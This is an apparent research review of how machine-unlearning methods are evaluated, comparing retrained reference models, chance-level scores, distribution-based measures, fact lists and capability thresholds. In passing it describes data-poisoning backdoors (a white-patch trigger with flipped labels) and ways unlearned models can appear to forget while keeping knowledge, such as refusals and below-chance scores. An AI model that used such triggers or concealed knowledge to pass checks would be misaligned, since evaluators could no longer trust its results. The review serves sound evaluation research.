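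They also apply this argument to safety. A developer can reasonably delete documents that are dangerous in themselves, but people can assemble most hazards from texts that are harmless or have good uses. A high-school chemistry course, for example, contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all school chemistry to prevent this would be excessive. Whoever builds the retrained model has to decide which texts to remove, and anyone who uses that model as a baseline accepts that decision.

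Retraining can fail to remove an unwanted effect when the forget set contains only some of the data that causes it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) altered a small part of the data used to train image classifiers, usually 1%. In one test they added a small white patch to each altered picture and gave it a wrong label, so that the trained model would misclassify any picture with the patch. In another they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. They then assumed that the developer had found only some of the altered pictures. Retraining without 80% of them did not remove the effect, because the rest remained in the retain set. They write that retraining then "ceases to be a gold standard". *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats the point and adds that existing methods degrade rapidly when the developer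 has identified less than about 80% of the bad data.

On the white patch, one method came closer to the developer's real goal than retraining did. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set, removed the patch's effect when the developer had found only 10% of the altered pictures, though it also lowered overall accuracy. It failed completely on the mixed-up labels.

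The 80% figure will not carry over to biology, because the altered pictures all trained the model on the same simple pattern, and poisoning is designed to give a few examples a large effect. Still, Rathi and Radford saw something similar when they deliberately mislabelled medical text, and the first errors caused most of the damage to their filter.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, looked for the same gap in language models. They tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three kinds of forget set: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and the WMDP biology texts. For each forget set, they generated related texts that were worded very differently but that a model would predict better after training on the forget set. After unlearning, they scored the models on both sets of texts with seven common measures. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores on the two sets differed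 by more than half a standard deviation, and the related texts usually looked less forgotten than the forget set.

That is a failure for a novelist who wants a model to lose the ability to write in her fictional world. It may not be one by the standard of Yoon and colleagues, since a model retrained without the novel might also know the related text. Jia and colleagues can't tell whether it meets that standard, because they left out comparisons with a retrained model as too expensive.

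Even exact duplicates in the data can make a retrained model an unreliable reference. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, studied models that process both pictures and text. One popular test set has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so after a random split, about half of the questions in the forget set also appear in the retain set. A reference model trained on that retain set has therefore seen much of the material it was meant not to see. Khan, Laga and Sohel removed the duplicates before drawing conclusions, but nobody can remove paraphrases of a textbook as neatly.

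### Retraining without every example

The most direct answer to the problem of narrow forget sets keeps the retrained model and changes what the developer leaves out. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, start from the difference between training and learning. A model trains on a finite set of examples and, if all goes well, learns something that holds beyond them. Reversing the training on a forget set F they call *untraining*. *Unlearning* is their name for removing the whole concept or behaviour that F represents. Let F_full be every example of the concept in the training data D, and let F be the part of it that the developer has collected. Then

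> untraining: the altered model should match Train(D − F)
>
> unlearning: the altered model should match Train(D − F_full)

where matching means that the two distributions of models are indistinguishable. The method receives only F and has to generalise from it to the rest, much as a model generalises from its training examples to new cases.

This fixes the fault that Goel and colleagues found, at least in principle. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that in practice a developer may be unable to specify F_full, and that F alone does not determine the concept. For example, a forget set of fifty virology papers could be meant to remove virology, biology, or the prose style of scientific journals.

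The definition also assumes that each document either is an example of the concept or isn't. Rathi and Radford found at least one medical token in 77% of the documents in an educational web corpus. If one such token makes a document an example of medicine, F_full is about three quarters of that corpus, and the retrained model would also lack most other knowledge. If only documents mainly about medicine count, F_full is close to what their document filter caught, and the retrained model still lists the standard treatments for lung cancer. So defining F_full involves the same choice between a forget set that is too narrow and one that is too broad.

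Triantafillou and colleagues limit their proposal to concepts for which a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. They exclude general abilities such as edge detection, which an image model can learn from almost any picture. The same is probably true of planning and logical reasoning in a language model.

### Two runs on the same data

Training is random, so two models trained on the same documents can give noticeably different answers to the same prompt. Bogen and colleagues raise this in a discussion of copyright. An artist can't prove that her work caused a picture just by showing that a model retrained without her work produces a very different one, because a model retrained with her work might also produce a very different one.

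This objection is weak against the formal standard, because the definitions, including Triantafillou and colleagues' version, compare distributions of models rather than single models. *Erased, but Not Gone* makes the reply practical by proposing that evaluators should check whether the remaining difference between an unlearned model and retrained ones is random or structured. Another training run would also produce random differences, but a structured difference suggests that some trace of the forget set remains.

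The objection is stronger in practice, because researchers usually have only one retrained model. How much it matters depends on the measurement. Whether a model completes a sentence with a particular name may change from one training run to the next, but its average score over hundreds of questions changes much less. Suppose five filtered models, trained on the same documents in different orders, scored 34%, 35%, 35%, 36% and 37%. An unlearned model at 36% would be consistent with them, but one at 29% would not. Repeating EleutherAI's five-day training run five times would take 25 days on the same machine, which is expensive but possible for a model of that size.

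The choice of recipe causes more variation than chance does. Khan and colleagues call their own reference "not a gold-standard oracle" because it depends on one way of adapting the model, the retain set may contain related information, and other models trained on the same data may be equally valid. They produced 234 unlearned models, of which 170 kept a reasonable accuracy on the retained data. Of those 170, 132 were closer to the retrained model than the original model was when compared by their scores on the forget and retain sets, but 159 were further away when compared by their internal activity. Yoon and colleagues accept many ways of measuring distance, so their definition alone does not determine which of these results should count.

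The measure of internal activity works in that study because each unlearned model started from the same pretrained base as the retrained model it was compared with. Two models pretrained from different random starting points would organise their activity differently, so the raw distance between them would be large even if both had been trained without the data. For a subject learned in pretraining, comparisons of behaviour or relearning speed are therefore easier to interpret.

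### Harmful abilities from harmless documents

The safety researchers' objection would hold even if a developer could find every document on a subject. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capability. Knowledge, such as a fact, is fairly localised. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, and each piece may be harmless on its own. Their example is a model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits and rebuilds it from basic programming concepts. They consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the data to remove.

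They describe a scale of difficulty. Removing the effect of particular training examples is relatively simple, and removing general knowledge spread over many examples is harder. Harder still is knowledge that is dangerous only when certain people have it, such as details of software vulnerabilities, which a security team needs. The hardest to remove are abilities that no training example taught, which arise when language understanding combines with reasoning. The harder a target is to remove, the less well a list of documents can define it.

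If Barez and colleagues are right, the filtered model is too lenient a standard for safety. Their objection also applies to every other standard based on what a model has read, including the strictest, because even a model never exposed to the knowledge could work it out from what it does know. It applies as well to any method that leaves the neighbouring sciences alone, since a model could reconstruct the knowledge from them.

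There is not much evidence on how often a model can rebuild a removed subject from the data that remains. Barez and colleagues offer an analysis, not an experiment. The closest experiment, *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can identify a familiar city from distances scattered through its training data, which is much easier than rebuilding a missing field. EleutherAI's filtered models have since provided some evidence the other way. They scored near chance on the cloze test despite training on plenty of general biology, and further training on Wikipedia did not restore the subject. But those models were small, and the tests measure factual knowledge, while the argument is about capabilities. A later paper, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. It says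 the same of abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

Barez and colleagues raise two practical points that also weigh against the retrained model. They expect developers to revise the target repeatedly as people discover new forms that a harmful ability can take. Each revision of the forget set would require pretraining a new reference model. They also warn that removal can create blind spots, since a model that knows nothing about security flaws may be unable to avoid writing them into code. Rathi and Radford's results ease this worry for refusals, because their filtered models could still recognise medical text and learn to refuse questions about it. But spotting a subtle mistake in a text is much harder than recognising its topic.

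Bogen and colleagues add that harm depends on the user as well as the model. One harmless explanation may be all that a well-informed person lacked. A test score, whether the filtered model's or 25%, does not account for what the user already knows.

### Disagreements about words and about aims

Yoon et al. and Triantafillou et al. give the word "unlearning" opposite meanings. The table shows what the main participants call the two tasks and what each thinks a developer should aim for when removing a subject.

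| | Removing given documents | Removing a subject | Target for a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Machine unlearning | Suppression, editing, alignment or another name | Whatever policy the developer chooses |
| Triantafillou and colleagues | Untraining | Unlearning | A model retrained without any example of the subject |
| Jia and colleagues | Data-level unlearning | Knowledge-level unlearning | No knowledge that a model could derive from the forget set |
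| Barez and colleagues | Data removal | Unlearning for AI safety | No trace of the knowledge or behaviour in the forget set |
| Bogen and colleagues | Targeted removal | Mostly targeted suppression | Reasonable efforts, judged separately for each legal or policy purpose |

Triantafillou and colleagues disagree with Yoon and colleagues mostly about terminology. They write that the two groups have similar motivations, and both groups agree on what retraining without a given forget set achieves. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, if each qualifier came with its own guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues like such labels less, because "data unlearning" could describe either what the developer feeds to the method or what the method achieves. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion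 Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026), a materials science study, also treats the removal of wider knowledge as a separate objective, without disputing the terms.

Confused terminology leads people to use the wrong test. Membership inference, the standard privacy test, checks whether a model was trained on particular documents. A model can pass it on every document in the forget set and still know the subject from other documents, so passing doesn't show that the model is safe.

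People would still disagree about aims if they all used the same terms. The two aims can be told apart by asking whether the developer would still want the knowledge removed if the model had learned it from a document nobody objects to. For a patient's record, the answer is usually no, because a patient who later publishes the same facts in a memoir has chosen to make them public. For a hazardous subject, the answer is yes. Copyright cases vary, because a publisher may object to the use of one book or to any output that resembles its characters.

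A developer who isn't trying to remove a subject should use the retrained model as the standard. For a developer who is, researchers have not settled whether it is enough to match a model that never read about the subject, or whether the model must also be unable to work the subject out. Triantafillou and colleagues take the first view for concepts with a definable set of examples. Jia and colleagues and Barez and colleagues lean towards the second, which is much harder to achieve and may conflict with keeping the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences.

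### When the two aims coincide

Triantafillou and colleagues state the basic condition. If the forget set contains every example of the concept, then F equals F_full, and untraining and unlearning are the same task. They use a measure from earlier theoretical work to show how the two come apart otherwise. The *memorisation score* of a training example is

> Pr[right answer when training on D] − Pr[right answer when training on D without the example]

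If a model trained on an invented author's biography names his father's profession 90% of the time, and a model trained without it does so 5% of the time, the score is 0.85. Removing that one document from the training data removes the knowledge. For a fact that thousands of pages repeat, both probabilities may be 99%, so the score is zero. Matching the retrained model then means leaving the original model as it is, while removing the fact would require a large change.

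A model trained with differential privacy depends very little on any single document, so removing one document's influence takes no work, but the model may still know a subject thoroughly from all the documents about it. In the simplest form of the guarantee, a limit of ε for one document becomes kε for k documents. If ε is 0.1, one document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. For a thousand documents, the limit is e^100, which is too large to be useful.

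The same comparison works for a whole subject on a particular test. Retraining lowers the original model's score to the retrained model's, while a developer who wants the subject gone needs to lower it to chance. In EleutherAI's experiment, the model trained throughout on data filtered with the keyword list lost 7.6 points on the multiple-choice test, where reaching chance would have meant losing 18. On the cloze test it lost 11.9 points, when losing 11.3 would have brought it to chance. Retraining therefore met the developer's aim on the cloze test but fell about ten points short on the multiple-choice test, although hints in the answer options may account for part of that gap.

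The aims coincide only when the knowledge is confined to a few documents and the model can't infer it from the rest of the corpus. A patient's diagnosis and an invented author's birthplace meet both conditions. A narrow scientific topic may appear in few documents, yet the model could still infer it from the wider field. That may be one reason why, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering has produced more durable safeguards for entire scientific fields than for niche topics.

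A developer can bring removing the data closer to removing the subject by widening the forget set to include neighbouring material. The model then also loses whatever else that material taught, and roughly half of what EleutherAI's keyword list flagged was about something else. For traits such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost any text, a forget set would have to be the whole corpus to contain every example.

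## What other standards have been proposed, and how do their verdicts differ?

*Unlearning Imperative* (2025), a survey of the field, describes two goals for a model's performance on forgotten data: resembling that of a model trained without the data, or falling to random guessing. On EleutherAI's multiple-choice test the two are about ten points apart, so no model can meet both. Other researchers compare the unlearned model with a copy that takes little compute to make, with the full range of answers a retrained model might give, or with a written list of facts.

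### A score no better than guessing

The simplest standard is chance-level accuracy, which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) adopts it, counting accuracy close to 25% as success. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) still treats a lower WMDP score as stronger forgetting and reports results close to chance.

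This standard needs only a set of questions, not a second model or a list of documents, so it works even on a model whose training data is secret. But a model can score low for several reasons.

One proposed standard is refusal. Testers usually record whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so even a model that would otherwise decline is scored as choosing one. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP-Bio, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, compared with 94.2% after negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to avoid its old answers, and 62.5% after RMU. The RMU model's remaining choices were spread almost evenly over the other four options, which would look like guessing on the ordinary test.

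Choosing the fifth option doesn't prove that a model is hiding knowledge, since an honest model without the knowledge would choose it too. But the NPO model also replaced parts of its written answers with rows of asterisks and slashes, and sometimes produced gibberish. *Leak@k* counts this as effective removal but acknowledges some over-unlearning.

The target of 25% may itself be wrong. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people rated 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. The model in that study scored 58% before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, its score would be

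> (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

If it could answer all 20 harmless questions, it would score 37%, the same as the model after unlearning. A model that scored 25% would have lost harmless knowledge as well.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked whether the texts supplied with WMDP for unlearning contain the answers to its questions. They searched the texts for any word of seven or more letters from the correct answer and found one for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read five of the cybersecurity matches closely and found that only one text helped with its question, while the others just shared a word such as "address" or "checksum". One of the five questions asks for the output of a short program, so a model has to trace the code to answer it.

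Hu and colleagues estimate that the texts teach 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five matches are a very small sample, and Hu and colleagues did not read the biology matches in the same way. Still, the estimate would explain why their method, which targets what the texts contain, lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. RMU lowered it much further, which they attribute to RMU disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field. A method that brings the program question down to chance has probably damaged the model's ability to read code.

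General exams are poor at detecting damage to the harmless knowledge closest to the forgotten subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that a model can lose much of this "boundary knowledge" while its overall MMLU score stays high. If all 57 MMLU subjects counted equally, a model that lost 40 points on each of two subjects would drop only 1.4 points on average.

A score far below chance suggests that the model still recognises the right answers. *Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* includes a check that would detect this. It trains a simple classifier on half of the questions to predict the right answer from the model's scores for the four options, then tests it on the other half. After successful unlearning, the classifier should get 25%. A model that always gives the right answer the lowest score would get 0% on the ordinary test, but the classifier could learn to pick the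 lowest-scored option and get 100%.

Even so, a model could score below chance without recognising the answers. The longest option is correct on 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions, so a model that avoided it and guessed among the other three would score 18% without knowing any biology. Testing the model on the options without the questions, as EleutherAI did with three larger models, would show whether it avoids the longest option.

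### A model that never met the subject

A developer can also aim to match the behaviour of a model that was never exposed to the unwanted material. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a similar standard, that an unlearned model should predict examples of a concept no better than a model that never trained on any of them. Cho and colleagues' ideal is also a model that never saw the unwanted data, although they use a retrained model to represent it in their experiments.

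Nobody has a model retrained without all the data that teaches a whole subject. Developers can only get closer to one by filtering out a wider range of data, and Glarou and Jaggi point out that even sophisticated filters only estimate which data will teach a model the subject.

The filters EleutherAI used for its released models varied widely in how much they removed. The mildest removed a document only if the keyword list flagged it and the classifier then scored it at least 0.5 for dangerous content. It removed 0.94% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 2.02% in the annealing phase. The keyword list alone removed about nine times as many in the main phase. An even wider filter would have to remove general biology, then medicine and chemistry, as the strict filter in *Beyond Data Filtering* did.

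It is hard to know when a filter has removed enough. One approach is to keep widening it and watch the test score. If the score keeps falling, the narrower filter was letting knowledge through. If it levels off, the remaining points probably come from elsewhere. EleutherAI ran a small version of this check in the annealing phase. Filtering with the keyword list alone, instead of the list and classifier together, removed nearly twice as many documents but did not lower the multiple-choice score, which seems to have levelled off at about 35%.

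If knowledge of general biology and hints in the options account for that score, a model that never saw the data might also get about 35% on this test, and chance level would be too strict a target. But the check is weak because all the filters rely on the same keyword list, so a document that the list misses stays in every corpus.

Allouah and colleagues, whose work Triantafillou and colleagues describe, make the choice of width more precise. They treat the material to remove and the material to keep as two probability distributions, and the developer builds a training set that is statistically far from the first and close to the second. This doesn't settle how far is far enough, but it expresses the trade-off as two distances that a developer can measure and report.

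Using a model trained on very broadly filtered data as the reference creates its own error. If the filter removed all chemistry, the reference lacks even school chemistry, so an unlearned model that kept it will wrongly appear to have failed.

### Stand-ins for retraining

When retraining the model would take too much compute, Yoon and colleagues suggest using an earlier checkpoint, a smaller retrained model or a repeat of the fine-tuning as the reference instead.

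If the developer saved a checkpoint before training on the unwanted data, using it as the standard requires no further training. EleutherAI, for example, published checkpoints of its models from after 500 billion tokens, before annealing. For a document that appeared only in the annealing data, such a checkpoint would be a reasonable stand-in for a model retrained without the document. But it also lacks everything else the model learned from the last 50 billion tokens, so an unlearned model should not match it on other topics.

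A smaller retrained model can substitute for a full-size one when the data is spread throughout pretraining, as biology data is. This requires two small pretraining runs, one with the data and one without. The results may not apply to a large model, because the effect of filtering changes with model size.

Most experiments repeat the fine-tuning, as TOFU and *MUSE* do. Hu and colleagues set explicit limits for the comparison with the retrained model. On text that a model should forget, a score between 0.3 and 1.5 times the retrained model's counts as a success, provided that the model has kept enough of its general ability. A score below 0.3 times the retrained model's counts as severe over-unlearning. On the Harry Potter part of *MUSE*, the original model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.594, and the retrained model 0.289. After RMU, the average was 0.002. This is a failure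 by these limits, though it would be nearly perfect if lower were always better. The RMU model also scored zero on the material it should have kept.

For Hubble, one of their benchmarks, the developers pretrained models of 8 billion parameters from scratch, so the reference is a model pretrained without the forget set rather than a stand-in. The test has the models complete a passage and measures overlap with the original wording. On passages built from a database of facts, the original model scored 1.000 and the retrained model 0.119. On literary texts from Project Gutenberg, the scores were 0.197 and 0.169. The original model had barely memorised the literary texts, so by the limits above it would pass on them without any unlearning.

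A reference is therefore informative only if it differs clearly from the original model. Khan and colleagues made this a precondition, requiring a gap of at least 0.15 in how well the two models had memorised the forget set. Under their training recipe, a well-known benchmark of invented personal profiles had a gap of only 0.13.

Their results also show that "lower is better" fails when unlearning damages the model. Among the unlearned models that still performed well on the retained data, a lower score on the forgotten questions generally meant the model was closer to the reference. Stronger unlearning pushed the score below the reference's and also destroyed performance on the retained data. Among these damaged models, ranking the methods by how little they remembered reversed the ranking by closeness to the reference.

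### Comparing everything a model might answer

Because scores on chosen answers can mislead, as TOFU's forget quality did, Cho and colleagues compare the full range of answers that the two models might give. Their measure is called FADE, for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. For each question, the tester samples 100 answers from the retained-data model and 100 from the unlearned model, and calculates how probable each model finds every one of them:

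> FADE = average of log(P_retained / P_unlearned) over answers from the retained-data model
>
> + average of log(P_unlearned / P_retained) over answers from the unlearned model

P is the probability that a model assigns to an answer. FADE is zero when the two models behave identically and has no upper limit.

Suppose we test a model by asking for the profession of a fictional author's father, who was a florist. The table gives hypothetical probabilities for four possible replies.

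| Reply | Retained-data model | Second retained-data model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florist (correct) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Dermatologist | 50% | 45% | 1% |
| Photographer | 39% | 44% | 1% |
| A refusal | 1% | 1% | 88% |

All three models give the correct answer a probability of 10%, so scoring only that answer would not distinguish them. FADE is 7.2 between the first retained-data model and the unlearned one, but only about 0.01 between the two retained-data models.

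Cho and colleagues trained several retained-data models with different random seeds and treated the FADE between them as the lowest value an unlearned model could be expected to reach. They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter model. None came near that value, including one that had nearly perfect forget quality on the largest forget set. With two of the methods, the unlearned model moved further from the retained-data model the longer the method ran.

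Unlearned models can answer very differently from models trained only on the retained data. When asked about one invented author's father, the retained-data models guessed respectable professions. Three of them assigned the reply "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%, while a model trained to prefer refusals assigned it about one in a billion. That model answered either that the subject was beyond its understanding or that the father was a civil engineer. Another unlearned model repeated the word "narratives". The retained-data models also disagreed with each other. "A professional videographer" had a probability of 30% in one and less than 0.2% in another, so anyone comparing an unlearned model with retrained ones needs several retrained models to know how much disagreement is normal.

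The same team applied FADE to image generators that had unlearned a painter's style. The usual test is whether a separate classifier still recognises the style, and two of the four methods scored 98% to 100% on it for Van Gogh. By FADE, all four did worse than no unlearning. The unlearned generators were 149 to 328 away from a generator trained only on the retained data, while the original, which could still paint like Van Gogh, was 108 away. Two retained-data generators were 1.9 apart. A generator that has never seen Van Gogh's pictures still paints in some style when asked for his, in this case with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. The two generators that did best on the usual test produced pictures with no particular style, which could reveal to an outsider what had been removed.

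FADE measures how close a model is to one trained without the removed data, so it is useful only to people who want that closeness. For a privacy request, a lack of closeness is a serious fault. But it would be strange for a developer who just wants the style gone to prefer a generator that can still imitate Van Gogh.

It also requires retraining, sampling, and access to each model's probabilities. Its result depends on the prompts in the test. Because it compares only outputs, the bilingual model that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained to imitate an English-only one would probably have passed, even though that model relearned Korean much faster.

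Other researchers still score models on chosen answers but try to correct the scores. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) pick out the core tokens of an answer, use a validation set to correct for bias in the model's confidence in those tokens, and then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as TOFU does.

### Tests that need no second model

*Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for traces of training that doesn't need a retrained model. Every picture in a training set adjusts the same parameters, so a trained model's responses to those pictures should be slightly related to one another, and more so than its responses to pictures it never trained on.

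The tester randomly splits the forget set into two equal halves, runs both through the model, and records its internal activity. A standard statistic, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly the two sets of responses depend on each other, with zero meaning they are independent. The tester repeats the calculation 200 times with one half in a different order to get a range of values, then does the same for a small set of known training pictures and a small set of pictures that were not in the training data. The model passes if the values for the forget set are closer to those for the pictures it never trained on than to those for the training pictures.

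Zhang and colleagues tried the test on retrained image classifiers whose training data they knew. With sets of 400 pictures, the F1 score for telling the two kinds of set apart ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, depending on the model and the data, where guessing would give about 0.5. With 2,000 pictures, the range was 0.73 to 1.00. So the test needs fairly large sets. It also needs access to the model's internal activity and some records of what was in the training data.

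The paper's forget sets were random samples of the training data. Documents in a forget set about one subject, such as virology, resemble one another whether or not the model trained on them. The comparison sets would have to be equally alike, for instance virology papers that the model trained on and others that it did not. The main experiments also used image classifiers, which are far smaller than language models.

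The larger limitation, which membership inference shares, is that a model can pass and still know the subject from other documents. Deeb and Roger's test also needs no retrained model, and it is better suited to checking whether a subject has been removed because it tests for the facts themselves.

### A list of facts to lose and facts to keep

A developer can also write down what the model should no longer know. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark called SUITE, which lists 25 facts to forget for each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

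Each fact is tested with three types of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question states the fact and asks for the topic. An indirect question describes the topic without naming it, for example as the disaster of January 1986. Each type has 15 variants, so there are 45 questions per fact. The model counts as having forgotten a fact only if none of its answers reveals it.

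This rule is demanding because a model that reveals a fact only occasionally is still likely to fail. If a model revealed the fact in 5% of its answers, independently each time, it would have a 90% chance of revealing it at least once in 45 answers. Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the true probability would be lower.

The facts to keep are graded by distance from the topic. The closest questions are about the same shuttle's earlier flights, followed by questions about the Columbia disaster and then unrelated accidents. Some questions resemble the forgotten ones only superficially, such as those about how long after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres and the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench.

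The detailed list changed the verdict on several methods. Peleg and colleagues first trained models to forget the Challenger disaster using data adapted from an earlier benchmark. After RMU, a model revealed 4% of the facts when asked the earlier benchmark's direct questions, but 100% when asked all of SUITE's questions. After NPO, the figures were 16% and 96%. Another method left few of the facts but also lowered the score on look-alike questions from 36% to 6%.

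Training on SUITE's examples, which mark the boundary between the two lists, helped every method except RMU. With NPO, the share of facts revealed after unlearning fell from 96% to 12%. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the choice of method. Each topic has only 25 facts, so one fact changes a result by four percentage points, but most of these differences are much larger.

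Someone has to write both lists, and the standard can only be as good as they are. It is based on the model's answers, so a polite refusal counts as forgetting. The best-performing method, which the team developed itself, trains the model to reply that it cannot verify the information. That may be all a public figure wants from a company's chatbot, but it doesn't show that the facts have been removed from the model's parameters.

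A retrained model could also fail SUITE's rule, for instance if it learned the date of the Challenger disaster from a history of the 1980s.

Writing 25 facts about a single event is practical, but a field such as virology would need thousands. WMDP-Bio combined with MMLU is a rough version of such a list, without the graded questions near the boundary. A list of facts also can't cover an ability, such as planning an experiment.

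### How much the model helps a novice

AI companies use a different kind of threshold, based on dangerous capabilities, when they decide how to release a model. The introduction to EleutherAI's paper quotes three examples from 2025. Google DeepMind expected that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level for "harmful novice uplift", help that lets an untrained person do something dangerous. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training develop dangerous weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

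Nobody appears to have proposed such a threshold as a standard for unlearning, and EleutherAI mentions it only as a reason for its work. The standard would compare people who use the unlearned model with people who have only ordinary sources, and require the difference to stay below a limit. It would be a more direct measure of the harm developers want to prevent than any test score.

Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and even harder to run safely. The result would depend on the participants and their search tools. A weak model could also pass without any unlearning. The threshold therefore tests whether a model is safe to release, but gives little evidence of whether an unlearning method has worked.

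### The same scores under two standards

In EleutherAI's multiple-choice results, the unfiltered model scores about 43% and the filtered one about 35%, with chance at 25%. Four hypothetical unlearned models score 40%, 35%, 25% and 15%. One developer aims for chance level, and another aims for the filtered model's score, using that model as a stand-in for the retrained one. Both accept scores within three points of their target, roughly the sampling error on this test.

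The last two columns repeat the exercise with the cloze results, which round to 36%, 24% and 25%.

| Unlearned model's score | Multiple choice, aiming for chance (25%) | Multiple choice, aiming for the filtered model (35%) | Cloze, aiming for chance (25%) | Cloze, aiming for the filtered model (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fails, 15 points too high | Fails, 5 points too high | Fails, 15 points too high | Fails, 16 points too high |
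| 35% | Fails, 10 points too high | Passes | Fails, 10 points too high | Fails, 11 points too high |
| 25% | Passes | Fails, 10 points too low | Passes | Passes |
| 15% | Fails, 10 points too low | Fails, 20 points too low | Fails, 10 points too low | Fails, 9 points too low |

On the multiple-choice test, the two developers agree about the models at 40% and 15% and disagree about the two in between. The model at 35% still has 56% of the original model's advantage over guessing. The developer who aims for chance counts that as a failure, while the other expects that score because a model that never read the removed documents gets the same. The model at 25% has lost 18 points. Leaving out the documents would have lowered its score by only 8, so the second developer counts the other 10 as damage.

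A third developer, who follows the common rule that a lower score means stronger forgetting, would choose the model at 15%, which the other two reject.

On the cloze test the two targets are one point apart, and all the verdicts agree. The choice of standard matters only where a filtered model still scores well above chance, and whether EleutherAI's filtered models did so depended on the question format. The choice would matter more for a larger model if that model learned more of the subject from a filtered corpus.

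The multiple-choice verdicts also depend on what a model without the knowledge would score. If hints in the options added five points, such a model would get 30%, and the models at 35% and 25% would be equally far from the target. The 25% score could come from ignorance, refusal or scrambled processing, and measuring how quickly the model relearns the knowledge would help tell these apart.

### Matching the standard to the aim

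*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts evaluation by purpose and names a typical failure for each. For privacy, the failure is that someone can still recover the personal data. For safety, it is that someone can bring back a skill the method suppressed, and the survey puts robustness first among the checks. When the aim is to correct bad data, the harm may shift to other groups. The table combines these failures with the standards above.

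| Aim | Standard that suits it | What to check besides |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one person's record, or a text added in fine-tuning | Repeated fine-tuning without the data, compared by whole output distributions | Whether an outsider can tell that the record was ever there |
| Verify a deletion when nobody can retrain | Test of statistical independence, so far shown mainly on image classifiers | Whether the comparison data resembles the deleted data |
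| Undo bad data when the developer has found only part of it | A model that trained on none of the bad data, which researchers can build in experiments | Whether the harm has moved to other groups |
| Make a company's chatbot stop discussing an event or someone's private life | A list of facts to lose and to keep | Indirect questions, and knowledge close to the boundary |
| Remove a hazardous subject from a model that anyone can download | A filtered model, with chance level as a second target on more than one test format | Relearning speed, and harmless knowledge in neighbouring fields |
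| Stop a hosted model from answering questions on a hazardous subject | Chance level, with refusals counted separately | Rephrased questions, and general ability |
| Decide whether a model is safe to release | A limit on how much it helps novices | What the same people can do with a search engine |
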